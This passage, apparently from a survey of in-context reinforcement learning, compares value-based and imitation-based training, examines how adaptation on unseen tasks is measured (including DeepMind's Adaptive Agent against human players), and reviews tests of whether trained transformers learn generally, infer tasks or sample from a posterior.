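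Suppose a random walker stands one cell to the right of the goal, in a version of Dark Room where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A model that copies the walker gives every action a probability of 20 per cent. A model that learns values with $\gamma=0.9$ arrives at 1 for moving left, 0.9 for staying put and 0.81 for the other three moves. A value method can therefore learn everything it needs from random behaviour that would be useless to copy.

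Taking the maximum over estimated action values is risky because the network may overrate an action that never appears in the data. No recorded reward can then correct the mistake, and the inflated value spreads to earlier states. Methods for fixed datasets limit this by lowering the estimated values of unrecorded actions or by keeping the policy close to the recorded ones.

Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, tested both the benefit and the risk. They kept the transformer from algorithm distillation, replaced its training objective with several kinds of value learning, and compared the results on more than 150 datasets from grid worlds and simulated moving bodies. In the grid worlds, performance over 100 test episodes, measured as a share of an expert's, improved by 16.6 per cent with plain Q-learning and by 28.8 per cent with conservative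 Q-learning, which lowers the values of unrecorded actions. Such safeguards mattered more for the moving bodies, where actions are continuous and no dataset can cover them all. A value method without safeguards did worse than algorithm distillation, while the two with safeguards did better in most settings.

The value methods' advantage over algorithm distillation was largest when the data was poor. Algorithm distillation did badly when the data came from early in the source's training, included only one history per task, or had its episodes in random order. On XLand-MiniGrid, with 1 per cent of an existing dataset, it scored 0.22, while the value methods scored 0.40 to 0.46. In earlier work, algorithm distillation had needed a hundred times as much data to reach about 0.4. It was competitive when the data came from late in training and covered many tasks, and in the small Dark Room it was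 slightly ahead with one history for each of 20 or 40 goals. Tarasov and colleagues tuned the value methods less than algorithm distillation, so the results may understate the gains.

Lin and colleagues trained on even weaker data, including purely random actions, and again found that learning values usually beat predicting the recorded actions. In Dark Room, their model earned an average of 14.5 after training on random data, compared with 0.4 for a copy without access to its context. Imitation did better in Dark Key-to-Door, where rewards are very rare, when the training data came from an expert. They also tried a simulated kitchen and an ant-shaped robot in a maze, where the success rate was 36 per cent with values and 27 per cent with imitation. These maze averages leave out every evaluation on which a model scored zero, and they do not claim statistical significance. Their baseline copies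 whatever the data collector did, so this comparison does not measure learning values against predicting good best-action labels.

Their theory shows how much a value method depends on coverage. The bound on lost reward contains the factor $\sqrt{L}$, where $1/L$ is the probability of the rarest history in the data. If an agent chooses at random among five actions at each step of a single 20-step episode of Dark Room, any particular sequence of actions has probability $5^{-20}$, so $\sqrt{L}$ is about ten million and the bound is too large to be informative. The error also shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of recorded trajectories, so halving it takes 16 times as many trajectories.

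### Combining a prior with the new evidence

The value models described so far take the action with the highest estimate and have no explicit way to explore. Berkes, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning through Bayesian Fusion of Context and Value Prior*, add one. Their method, SPICE, trains several value estimators on top of one transformer. The average of their estimates serves as a prior for each action's value, and their disagreement shows how uncertain that prior is. On a new task, a fixed formula combines the prior with the rewards in the context. For a bandit, the estimate for arm $a$ is

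$$\hat\mu_a=\frac{N_a\,\mu_a^{\text{prior}}+n_a\,\bar r_a}{N_a+n_a}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the average reward over $n_a$ real pulls, and the prior counts as $N_a$ imaginary ones. If the prior puts an arm at 0.8 with the weight of 4 pulls, and 16 real pulls average 0.4, the estimate is 0.48. In longer tasks, past steps count for more if they come from states that the transformer represents as similar to the current one. SPICE then adds a bonus for uncertainty and takes the action with the highest total.

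Berkes and colleagues prove that a wrong prior in a bandit costs only a fixed amount. After $T$ pulls, regret is at most

$$\sum_{a}\left(\frac{32\sigma^2\log T}{\Delta_a^2}+4N_a\left|\mu_a^{\text{prior}}-\mu_a\right|\right)+\text{constant}$$

where the sum covers the inferior arms, $\sigma$ measures the noise, $\mu_a$ is the arm's true average and $\Delta_a$ is the gap between it and the best arm's. If the true average in the example is 0.4, the bad prior adds at most 6.4 to the regret, however long the agent plays. Their theorem for tasks with many steps is less convincing. It assumes that the value targets are correct on average, but those targets include the network's own estimates. The abstract that Mila, the Quebec AI institute, gives for the same work mentions a regret analysis only for bandits.

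SPICE can train on any recorded experience, including random behaviour. On bandits with five arms, its regret stayed close to that of UCB. In a 10-by-10 Dark Room, it quickly reached high returns, while a decision-pretrained transformer's returns were near zero. This result is weak evidence about how the two methods compare in general, because Berkes and colleagues deliberately trained the transformer on useless labels, which were random arms in the bandits and the last action of a random walker in Dark Room. The experiment does confirm that SPICE can learn from data that offers no useful behaviour to imitate.

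A method can also use context only while it trains. In *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that two similar-looking states may belong to different subtasks with different values. For each state, their method retrieves the recorded steps with the most similar states, and a transformer estimates a local value function from them, using attention layers that can carry out temporal-difference updates. The method needs only a fixed dataset from the task at hand. Reported gains are up to 16.4 per cent on simulated kitchen tasks, 8.8 per cent on locomotion tasks and 6.3 per cent on tasks with a robotic hand. But Xu and colleagues use these values to train an ordinary policy, which runs without retrieved context. The finished agent does not adapt after deployment, so it falls outside in-context reinforcement learning as defined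 here.

### Choosing a training route

The choice between the three routes depends largely on what a team already has. Reinforcement learning over lifetimes suits teams with a fast simulator, and it is the only one of the three that directly rewards efficient exploration. Algorithm distillation is easy to try for teams with complete learning histories. For teams with mixed logs and no reliable labels, a cautious value method is the most promising option, provided the logs contain the actions that matter.

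| | Reinforcement learning over lifetimes | Imitating learning histories | Predicting the best action or its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The agent's own experience, fresh or stored, from many tasks | Ordered histories of agents improving on many tasks, real or artificial | Any experience of many tasks; value methods need it to cover good actions |
| Labels | None, only rewards | The next action of the source algorithm or demonstrator | The best action in each query state; value methods need only rewards |
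| Simulator access | Throughout training | Only to record histories, if none exist | Only to collect data or compute labels, if none exist |
| Known failures | Sensitive to initial weights; large transformers may need a teacher; low discount factors make exploration worthless | Copies the source's slowness; struggles with few, unordered or low-quality histories | Useless labels produce useless behaviour; value methods can overrate untried actions and struggle when rewards are very rare |

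## Measuring improvement on unseen tasks

Researchers can test for improvement in context in the same way whichever route produced the agent:

1. Keep some tasks out of training, and freeze the weights.
2. Pick one of these held-out tasks and clear the agent's memory.
3. Let the agent play $k$ episodes, keeping its memory through each reset.
4. Record the return of the last episode only.
5. Repeat with other tasks and other values of $k$, and plot the score against $k$.

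A rising curve means that the agent does better with more experience of the task. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two other scoring rules. One adds up the return over the first $k$ episodes, and the other allows $k$ unscored episodes and scores the next one. The methodical searcher in Dark Room earned 0, 0, 10 and 16 in its first four episodes. With $k=3$, it gets 10 out of 16 for its third episode, 10 out of 48 in total, and 16 out of 16 after three unscored episodes. The total is the most useful figure if mistakes during learning have serious consequences, but it mixes the speed of learning with the agent's final level.

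### Why the first episode is a different test

Suppose a reward lies behind one of six doors, and an agent can open one door per episode. In 60 per cent of tasks, the reward is behind the first door. One agent always opens that door. Another opens the doors in random order, remembers which were empty, and returns to the reward once it has found it. The table gives each agent's chance of success in the last episode.

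| Episodes allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens the first door | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Searches and remembers | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The first agent is still ahead after three episodes, although it has learned nothing from them. Its score depends on what it learned in training about such tasks in general. An ideal agent would try the first door and then search the others, so it would start at 0.60 and still reach 1.00.

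Training can easily produce the first agent. *Connect the Dots* (2026) analyses a bandit with two actions, where the context shows which one is right. If one action is right too often in training, the policy can raise its average reward by favouring that action whatever the context shows. If the training tasks are balanced enough, training converges on a policy that uses the context.

An agent that adapts can also produce a flat curve. *METTA* reports strong returns from the first episode and little change afterwards on a task where a simulated body has to run at an unknown speed. The agent probably works out the speed within the first episode, so only a plot of reward at each step would show the improvement.

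*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* treats scoring well in the first episode and improving with more episodes as separate abilities, and requires an adaptive agent to have both. To choose training settings, Bauer and colleagues ranked one agent above another only if it did at least as well at every $k$ and better at some. By this rule, neither agent in the table ranks above the other.

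### How DeepMind scored the Adaptive Agent

A 2026 review, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, still calls the Adaptive Agent the state of the art in its field. DeepMind tested it on lifetimes of $k$ episodes, with $k$ set to 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13. Training lifetimes had at most six episodes, so those with 8 and 13 were longer than any the agent had trained on. Because the agent observes how many episodes remain, DeepMind had to run separate lifetimes for each value of $k$.

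The main test set contains 1,000 generated tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. Their landscapes are new, and the program rejected any task whose goal and rules had appeared together in training.

Total rewards in XLand differ widely between tasks, so 16 points may be excellent on one and poor on another. To put the tasks on a common scale, Bauer and colleagues fine-tuned the agent on the test tasks. They used its best last-episode reward on each task to estimate the achievable reward, then divided every other reward on that task by it. If the fine-tuned agent earned 20 on Wrong Pair Disappears (an invented figure), rewards of 0, 13 and 16 would become scores of 0, 0.65 and 0.8. A score of 1 therefore means that an agent did as well as one trained on the task, which may fall well short of perfect.

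Single runs are noisy because the player starts facing a random direction and the agent chooses its actions partly at random. Bauer and colleagues did 50 runs of every combination of task and $k$. Averaging these runs cut the largest standard deviation of a task's score from 0.43 to 0.06.

The Adaptive Agent's improvement on over 80 per cent of the test set was especially large from the first episode to the second. An agent's scores can also rise because it started badly, but the control trained on single episodes did no better on its first attempts than the Adaptive Agent, which rules out this explanation.

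The 30 hand-made single-player tasks are a harder test of how well the agent handles variety. In Push, Don't Lift, hidden rules destroy any object the player picks up, so it has to push objects with its body. In Don't Peek, the player earns reward from the start but destroys any object it looks at, so the best policy is to stare at the sky. The agent did not train on these tasks, but Bauer and colleagues used its scores on them to choose the settings for their best agent. That makes them a slightly less independent test than the 1,000 generated tasks, though the team says it did little tuning.

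### The comparison with human players

DeepMind also recruited 100 people to play the 30 hand-made tasks. Each player first completed 23 practice tasks of increasing difficulty to learn the controls and how XLand works. Players would remember a task if they repeated it, so each player attempted each task only once, with $k$ set to 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 episodes. Each player got the tasks in a different order, with similar tasks kept apart. Technical problems spoiled 3.4 per cent of the 3,000 lifetimes, which left an average of 19.3 players for each combination of task and $k$.

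The median scores of both the agent and the human players rose with more episodes. On most tasks the agent's rose at least as fast as the humans', especially over the first few episodes. Their absolute scores are harder to compare. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, but they saw a much sharper image than the agent (800 by 600 pixels, against 96 by 72) and had unlimited time to read the goal and any visible rules before each episode. To allow for such differences, Bauer and colleagues also plotted each group's scores as a share of its own best score, which makes rates of improvement easier to compare but removes information about who played better.

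On some tasks, only people or only the agent succeeded. In Spacer Tool, the player has to use a third object to push two others together, because lifting or touching either one destroys it. People solved this but the agent did not, probably because such situations are extremely rare in XLand. In a version of Small Workstation with all the rules visible, the player has to combine eight objects on a high plateau without knocking any over the edge. Only the agent succeeded. Since there were no rules to discover, it probably did better because of its fine control, and the result is little evidence about learning.

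"Human timescale" refers to the time an agent spends on a new task after training. The agent improved about as quickly as people did over eight 40-second episodes, which take a little over five minutes. The phrase does not cover the agent's earlier training, which took 100 billion steps, all in XLand, compared with at most 2,400 in the eight episodes. The human players had 23 practice tasks and whatever they had learned in the rest of their lives. The study compares how quickly the agent and people can use very different kinds of prior experience in XLand, and it gives no reason to expect the same speed from the agent anywhere else.

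### Where the improvement stops

The Adaptive Agent levelled off after 13 episodes unless it had trained on longer lifetimes, and it also made imperfect use of demonstrations. In one test, the fine-tuned agent controlled the player for the first episode while the Adaptive Agent received the usual observations. The Adaptive Agent then took over. Its median score was higher at every point than without the demonstration, but in its first episode in control it did worse than the fine-tuned agent had just done.

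Demonstrations helped most when the solution was a short route or used at most two production rules. With three or more rules, the agent tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring. Demonstrations of long routes did not help either, probably because they were too long for the agent's memory. In Small Workstation, the agent knocked objects out of place and ended up in situations the demonstration had not covered.

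In two of the test tasks, a path forks, with a black cube on the left and a yellow cube on the right. The tasks differ only in which cube is the goal. Without a demonstration, the agent did worse when the goal was the yellow cube, so it had apparently learned in training to prefer either black cubes or objects on its left. A demonstration largely removed the difference. If the test set had contained only the black-cube task, the agent would have seemed much more intelligent on its first attempt than it was.

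Expert human demonstrations gave similar results on six tasks. The agent scored near the maximum on two of them and beat the demonstrator, but it still failed on Spacer Tool. Bauer and colleagues conclude that a demonstration did not give the agent any ability it lacked, and that tasks like Spacer Tool may be too different from those it was trained on.

### Two players

DeepMind tested its two-player agent by pairing it with a copy of itself and giving both players the same goal. Scores rose with more episodes across almost 90 per cent of the test set. In Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly, an opaque wall separates the players, who must pass three objects across it in a particular order. With only a few episodes, the two copies explored, sometimes separately and sometimes together, but with more episodes they divided the work and took shorter routes.

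To check that the second player contributed, Bauer and colleagues selected the 216 test tasks that one player could solve alone. Two copies of the agent scored much higher than one copy with a partner that acted at random, on the first attempt and later. This is consistent with the copies dividing the work, but a random partner may also get in the way, so a partner that stood still would have been a better comparison. The test also doesn't show whether the agent can adapt to an unfamiliar partner, since a copy shares all its habits.

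### Test tasks that are too familiar

Researchers use "unseen task" to mean very different things. Moeini and colleagues explain that it means a new goal position in Dark Room, a new object or goal position in Meta-World's ML1 test, and an entirely new game in Procgen, a collection of 16 generated video games. If the test tasks are near-duplicates of the training tasks, an agent can do well by treating each one as the training task it most resembles. Such an agent's scores drop sharply on new kinds of task. Polubarov and colleagues' Vintix came close to its demonstrators on its training tasks, but reached only 47 per cent of their level on a new door-unlocking task and 31 per cent on a two-handed door-opening task.

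XLand's generated test set could also contain near-copies of training tasks. The program rejected exact repeats, but as described, this check would allow a task that differed from a training task only by having yellow and purple swapped.

Several recent papers separate training tasks from test tasks more strictly. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) trains simulated bodies on the lower part of a range of target speeds or directions and tests them on the rest. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on six kinds of grid-world task and tests on four others, and reports faster adaptation on those four than other variants of algorithm distillation. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) found that the official held-out tasks in two popular benchmarks for language-model agents belonged to the same groups as the training tasks, and that ordinary fine-tuning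 nearly reached the top score on one of the benchmarks. It therefore keeps the harder groups out of training.

### Task labels and weak comparisons

An agent that observes the goal's position or a task label can score well without using its memory. The signs are a high score in the first episode, no improvement in later episodes, and no drop in score when the tester clears the memory between episodes. Some of DeepMind's hand-made tasks help check for this because they come in two versions that differ only in whether the player can read the rules.

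The choice of measure can also make an agent look adaptive when it is not. If an agent never learns and has a one in three chance of success on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in six attempts is $1-(2/3)^6$, or 91 per cent. A plot of "tasks solved within $k$ attempts" would therefore climb from 33 per cent at $k=1$ to 91 per cent at $k=6$, while the last-episode score would correctly stay at 33 per cent.

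This fault matters most for language-model agents, whose developers often report success within a number of attempts. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared retrying without memory with three methods of carrying written lessons from one failed attempt to the next. It tested three models on two benchmarks, one of small web-page tasks and one of online shopping, and allowed six attempts. No method beat plain retrying in all six combinations of model and benchmark. On the shopping tasks, one method, Reflexion, raised one model's success rate from 39 to 55 per cent and lowered another's from 50 to 46.

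Measured against the same control, memory does help in some cases. On 231 long tasks in *The Compliance Trap* (2026), a second attempt raised three models' success rates by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points without memory and by 19.7 to 31.2 points with helpful memory. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) reports a smaller gain. Plain retrying fixed 29.8 per cent of failed software repairs, and various forms of memory added an estimated 5.5 to 9.9 points.

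If the context contains demonstrations, the comparison should include an agent that only copies them. *REGENT* (2024) describes one that finds the most similar recorded state and repeats the action taken there, with no trained network for choosing actions. Both agents also have to be given the same test. According to *Meta-World+*, researchers had drawn wrong conclusions about which method was better by comparing methods across versions of Meta-World with different reward functions.

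### Averages that hide failures

A few easy tasks can raise an average, so DeepMind reported the 20th percentile as well as the median. If the 20th-percentile score is 0.5, the agent scores at least 0.5 on 80 per cent of the tasks. *Vintix II* breaks its results down by domain. In eight of ten domains, the model did as well starting from an empty context as it did with expert demonstrations, but it did worse without them on the Meta-World and two-handed manipulation benchmarks.

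Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* that an average can mislead. They also tested cooperation with strangers, which DeepMind's two-player study had left open. Their agents cook and deliver meals with a partner in a simulated kitchen and lose points for wrong deliveries. The training partners had learned by reinforcement learning, while the test partners followed four kinds of hand-written rules and ranged from partners that contribute very little to partners that can do nearly everything alone. The table gives average returns over 100 episodes in one of the kitchens used in training.

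| Test partner | Algorithm distillation | Decision-pretrained transformer | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes very little | 0.0 | 0.0 | −4.6 |
| Stays in its own area | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |
| Follows a fixed sequence | 9.8 | 10.0 | 5.1 |
| Works well alone | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.2 |
| Average | 12.5 | 12.5 | 7.7 |

Both trained agents beat random play on average, but most of their return comes from games with the partner that needs little help. About half of their lead comes from the first two rows, where they earn nothing and random play loses points. Across all six training kitchens, algorithm distillation averaged 8.1, the decision-pretrained transformer 7.4 and random play 7.4. In two new kitchens, random play did best, averaging 8.0, compared with 2.6 for algorithm distillation and 6.9 for the decision-pretrained transformer.

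The curves over 100 episodes were almost entirely flat. Jing and colleagues confirmed this by subtracting the average return of the first 20 episodes from that of the last 20, a simple way to detect agents that have a respectable average return but do not improve. Longer contexts and larger models did not change the pattern, and neither did an offline version of AMAGO trained to maximise return. The benchmark covers only one game, and the switch from trained to hand-written partners is deliberately severe. Jing and colleagues also did not test an agent trained on a range of tasks close to XLand's, so their results do not contradict DeepMind's. The results show that methods which adapt well in Dark Room can fail to adapt at all when the unknown part of the task is another player.

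## Testing behaviour for learning, task inference and recall

An agent that scores 0, 0, 10 and 16 on a held-out goal in Dark Room has clearly improved, but the scores do not show how. Three explanations fit them:

- The agent has a general learning algorithm. It can find out which actions lead to reward even if the task is unlike anything in its training.
- The agent does task inference. It knows a family of tasks from training, works out which member it faces, and acts accordingly.
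- The agent relies on recall or a simple heuristic. It replays behaviour stored in training, copies an earlier success, or follows a rule of thumb that happens to suit the training tasks.

On a new goal position, all three can produce the same curve. Their predictions separate when the task changes in kind.

| Change to Dark Room | General learning algorithm | Task inference | Recall or heuristic |
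|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is in a cell that training left out | Finds it | Finds it, if the agent treats the cell as part of the family | A stored route fails, but "return to the rewarded cell" works |
| The controls are reversed | Learns the new controls by trying them | Fails, unless the controls varied in training | Walks away from the goal |
| Reward comes from carrying keys to matching boxes | Improves, though perhaps slowly | Treats the task as the nearest familiar one and soon stops improving | Works only if the old rule happens to fit |

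*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) uses a similar classification. A system that neither improves as it sees more examples nor copes with unfamiliar tasks has memorised its tasks. One that improves only on tasks very similar to its training tasks does task identification. One that also improves on significantly different tasks has a general-purpose learning algorithm.

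The boundary between task inference and general learning depends on how wide the family of tasks is. Identifying the right goal among 81 is a narrow skill, but an agent that could infer the rules of any small decision problem would be a general learner for such problems, even if it worked only by inference. The practical question is how far a task can differ from the training tasks before the agent stops improving.

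### A rule that nearly solves Dark Room

Laskin and colleagues concluded that their transformer had learned a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The strongest objection is that their tasks don't require one. In Dark Room, an agent can do nearly everything by returning to where the last rewarded episode ended, or wandering if there hasn't been one. This rule requires no planning or value estimates, because one success reveals the whole task.

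A rough calculation shows that an agent picking among the five actions at random visits about ten cells besides the centre in a 20-step episode, so its chance of finding the goal, averaged over all goals, is about one in eight per episode. Goals in the corners are the hardest to find, at roughly one in a hundred. The agent may also step off the goal again, so the rule works better if the agent returns to the cell where the reward arrived. Laskin and colleagues ran their tests in the Dark environments for 1,000 episodes, and an agent following the rule would almost always have found the goal by then. Its average return would climb steadily and level off near the maximum.

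The rule also explains why expert distillation fails. A network trained only on experts' successful episodes may pick a likely goal and keep walking to it, whether or not it receives any reward.

The paper's other results are harder to explain with the rule, some more than others. The training bandits favoured odd-numbered arms 95 per cent of the time. The bandit test reversed this bias and gave the agent 100 pulls on ten arms. Laskin and colleagues scored each agent on a scale where random choice gets 0 and UCB, the source algorithm, gets 1. Algorithm distillation and RL² both learned bandits like those in training, but only algorithm distillation came close to UCB on the reversed ones.

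An agent that had only memorised "pull odd-numbered arms" would have done badly. Repeating whichever arm last gave a reward would not do well either, because bandit rewards are partly luck. An agent has to compare results over several pulls to come close to UCB, so the Dark Room rule does not explain this result.

Task inference could explain it, however. In an invented example, the best arm gives a reward 90 per cent of the time, the others do so 10 per cent of the time, and arm 2 is the best arm in 1 per cent of training tasks. After three rewards in a row from arm 2, Bayes' rule raises its probability of being the best from 1 to 88 per cent. An agent that expects odd arms to be better would therefore waste some pulls on them but still have most of its 100 pulls left. Training would favour this expectation in RL² because it raises reward. UCB treats all arms alike, so a transformer that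 copies it should be less likely to favour odd ones. The result is good evidence that the transformer had learned something like UCB's rule for ten-armed bandits, but it is little evidence about other kinds of task.

In Dark Key-to-Door, fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 tasks appeared in training, so the transformer's near-optimal performance cannot have come from memorising whole tasks. The result is still compatible with the heuristic, because a small extension of the rule works for every task: go to where the first reward arrived, then to where the second one did. The key and door positions in the unseen tasks were also familiar from training, since across 2,000 training histories each of the 81 cells would have contained the key and the door about 25 times each.

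The transformer does better than the weak demonstrations it is given, so it isn't just copying them. But an agent following the rule "go to the rewarded cell" would also do better. If a demonstration wanders to the goal by step 11, an agent that knows which cell is rewarded can walk there in five steps.

However, under the rule, performance should jump once the record contains a reward, whereas Laskin and colleagues found that the transformer took longer to improve when the demonstration was weaker. Imitating a slow source would produce a gradual rise, but so could averaging runs that jump at different times. Plots of individual runs would show whether each agent improved gradually or jumped.

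The larger version of Dark Room is the hardest case for the rule. It has 288 cells besides the centre and gives a reward only once per episode. In 20 steps, a random walker visits only about ten cells and almost never reaches a corner 16 moves away. Algorithm distillation matched RL² in this room, so unless RL² also missed the distant goals, the transformer must have searched more purposefully than a random walker. The word "wander" therefore leaves out the hardest part of the task, deciding where to look next.

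So the heuristic explains much of the evidence from the grid worlds, but not the bandit result and probably not the search in the larger room. An agent that returns to rewarded cells uses its own trial and error with fixed weights, even if it can do nothing else. It therefore meets Run and Ding's definition of in-context reinforcement learning, and the objection applies only to the claim of generality.

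The length of the context supports that narrower objection. Two to four episodes of context were enough for near-optimal learning, which suits tasks where the agent only has to remember one success. In a large environment where the same action can have different results, an agent would have to compare many attempts, and the early ones might drop out of the context before it had seen enough. If an agent trained on Dark Room then learned to collect keys and unlock boxes, that would be much stronger evidence of a general algorithm, but Laskin and colleagues did not run such a test.

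### Does a trained network sample from a posterior?

The ideal form of task inference is posterior sampling, which is defined precisely enough to test for. Lee and colleagues proved that a perfectly trained decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) would match it. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether networks with ordinary amounts of training also match it.

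They use a broad definition. A network counts as a posterior sampler if its action probabilities have the form

$$\pi(a\mid D)=\int K(a\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

Here $D$ is the record so far, $\theta$ is a hypothesis about the arms' payouts, and $p(\theta\mid D)$ is the probability of $\theta$ given $D$. $K$ describes how the agent would act if it were sure of $\theta$. In Thompson sampling, $K$ always picks the best arm under $\theta$, but the definition allows any fixed $K$ and any prior. The definition depends only on behaviour, so the network doesn't have to store a posterior to satisfy it.

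Chen and colleagues test two conditions that follow from the definition, and the earlier bandit example shows what each requires. In that example, arm A has given a reward on 3 of 4 pulls and arm B on 1 of 2, and a posterior sampler picks B with probability 2/7.

One condition is that the order of the evidence must not affect the probability of picking B, because the posterior depends only on how often each arm has succeeded and failed. These six results can occur in 120 different orders, and the probability has to be 2/7 for every one of them.

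The other condition concerns imagined evidence. Suppose the agent imagines one more pull of B, which by its own estimate pays half the time. If the pull succeeds, the probability that B is the better arm rises to 17/42. If it fails, the probability falls to 7/42. The average is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{17}{42}+\frac12\cdot\frac{7}{42}=\frac{12}{42}=\frac27$$

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. If the average were 1/5 instead, a drop in the agent's confidence in B would be predictable before any new observation, so its estimate should already be lower.

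### What the tests found

Chen and colleagues used three kinds of bandit: five arms with normally distributed rewards, five arms that pay 0 or 1, and ten arms whose average payouts depend on two known features. They trained small transformers with four layers. For the first condition, they drew 5,000 bandits, recorded a context for each, and changed the contexts in two ways:

- They sorted the pulls from lowest reward to highest.
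- They replaced each arm's rewards with different numbers that had the same average. This is impossible when rewards can only be 0 or 1, so they left it out for those bandits.

Both changes leave the posterior unchanged. The null hypothesis is that the average change in the action probabilities is zero. Every test on the standard models rejected this hypothesis, at all context lengths and whether or not the network had collected the context itself.

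The second condition requires a model that can generate rewards, which a DPT cannot do, so Chen and colleagues built two variants. DPT′ predicts the best arm and its reward, while GDPT predicts the next action and reward in recorded runs of Thompson sampling. For each kind of bandit, they took a context, had the model generate 5,000 continuations, and compared its average action probabilities before and after.

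DPT′ failed every test, and GDPT failed all but two, which had p-values of 0.099 and 0.094. A p-value is the probability of a deviation at least as large as the one observed if the condition actually holds, and a value below 0.05 counted as a failure. Both exceptions came from bandits with rewards of 0 or 1 and contexts that the model had collected itself. Five of the other 13 tests in that group had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 and would no longer count as failures after a standard correction for running 15 tests.

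These failures occurred even in models that performed well. With normally distributed rewards, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling. Good performance is therefore not evidence that a model samples from a posterior.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the networks were just sensitive to the order of their context, as transformers often are. They rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that this order could not affect the output. The new versions passed the sorting test by construction but failed all the tests with replaced rewards, and DPT′ still failed all the tests with imagined continuations.

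### How large are the deviations?

Many of the p-values are below $10^{-100}$, but a test on enough contexts can give a tiny p-value even when the deviation is negligible. Suppose that sorting changes the probability of pulling B by 0.2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between contexts. The p-value would be about 0.48 in a test on 50 contexts and about $10^{-12}$ in a test on 5,000.

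The paper gives no numerical effect sizes, but it plots the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between the model's action probabilities and those of Thompson sampling. If one gives B a probability of 2/7 and the other 3/7, the distance is 1/7. For fixed contexts with normally distributed rewards, this distance stayed above zero for both variants, even though their decisions were about as good as Thompson sampling's.

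The p-values give a rough estimate of the effect sizes in standard deviations. For the standard DPT, with 50 recorded pulls and normally distributed rewards, sorting changed the probabilities by about a third of a standard deviation. P-values below $10^{-300}$ correspond to more than half a standard deviation, and the weakest DPT result, in the bandits with features, corresponds to less than a tenth. Many of the deviations are thus systematic, but we can't convert these figures into percentage points without knowing the standard deviations.

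The altered contexts are also unusual. A real run would almost never produce all its lowest rewards first, and the replacement rewards varied about twice as much as those in training. A network might be close to Bayesian on ordinary contexts but make errors on these. Such errors would still count against the idea that the network keeps a tally for each arm, since the alterations would not change the tally.

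Another problem with the DPT′ results is that the model's training labels are the rewards of the best arm, which are higher on average than an arm's rewards in general. In the example, B gives a reward half the time overall, but 17/24 of the time in the cases where B is the better arm. If the model generates B's rewards at that higher rate, and A's at the corresponding rate, the average probability of B after one step is 0.293 instead of 0.286. A perfectly trained DPT′ could therefore fail the test. GDPT's training data contains the rewards of whichever arm Thompson sampling chose, so its failures are more informative.

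The tests are evidence against exact posterior sampling in small bandit models, but they do not rule out approximate task inference. They also do not favour recall over learning, since many good learning algorithms do not sample from a posterior. UCB, for example, never samples from one, but it would pass the sorting test because it uses only tallies.

### Tasks of a new kind

Moving the agent to a different kind of task is a more direct test of generality. Whether a task counts as different depends on what the designers varied in training. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniRL*, point out that most benchmarks start from one seed task and vary only one aspect of it: the rewards, the way the world responds, or the labels on observations and actions. An agent can do well on such variants by task inference alone.

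The effect of the number of training tasks is clearest in image classification. *Automating AI Research*, a doctoral dissertation (Kirsch, 2025), describes transformers that learned to classify images from labelled examples in their context. Kirsch made each new task by scrambling the pixels of an image collection with a random matrix and shuffling the labels. As the number of tasks grew, the networks went from memorising tasks to identifying them, and then to learning new ones in general. A network trained on tasks made from handwritten digits also learned to classify other image collections. With the help of a separate network already trained on photographs, it reached about 45 per cent accuracy on photographs of ten kinds of object after 100 examples, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

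The transition could also come late in training. In one run, the loss hardly fell for about 35,000 steps, while performance on unseen tasks got worse, and then the loss dropped sharply. A tester examining that network at step 30,000 would have concluded that it could only memorise. Larger training batches shortened the plateau. Using the same labelling for part of each batch, which gave the network something easy to memorise first, also shortened it.

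*Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to reinforcement learning. They used algorithm distillation on PPO agents' histories, which they thinned out to show faster progress. Before training, they multiplied observations and actions by random matrices to turn each recorded task into many.

In Dark Room, for example, such a matrix could replace the coordinates $(x,y)$ with $(0.6x-0.8y,\ 0.8x+0.6y)$. A goal three columns and two rows from the centre would appear at $(0.2,\ 3.6)$, and a step to the right would change the two readings by 0.6 and 0.8. Because every task has a different matrix, a memorised route is useless, and the agent has to find out from experience what its readings and actions mean.

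*Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* then tests the trained agents on robotic control problems that were not in their training data. It reports in-context learning on Reacher (moving an arm to a target), Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and HalfCheetah (making a simulated body run). These tasks differ in their sensors, motors and physics, so a stored policy or a list of familiar goals would be of little use across them. The result is therefore stronger evidence of general learning than success on a new goal position.

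The cross-environment results are still preliminary. Kirsch and colleagues call them "early" in their slides and list longer contexts and training dynamics as matters to work on. The standard versions of these tasks also give frequent rewards, so an agent could improve by shifting towards actions that were followed by higher reward. This simple rule would work on many tasks, so whether to call it a heuristic or a basic learning algorithm is largely a matter of definition.

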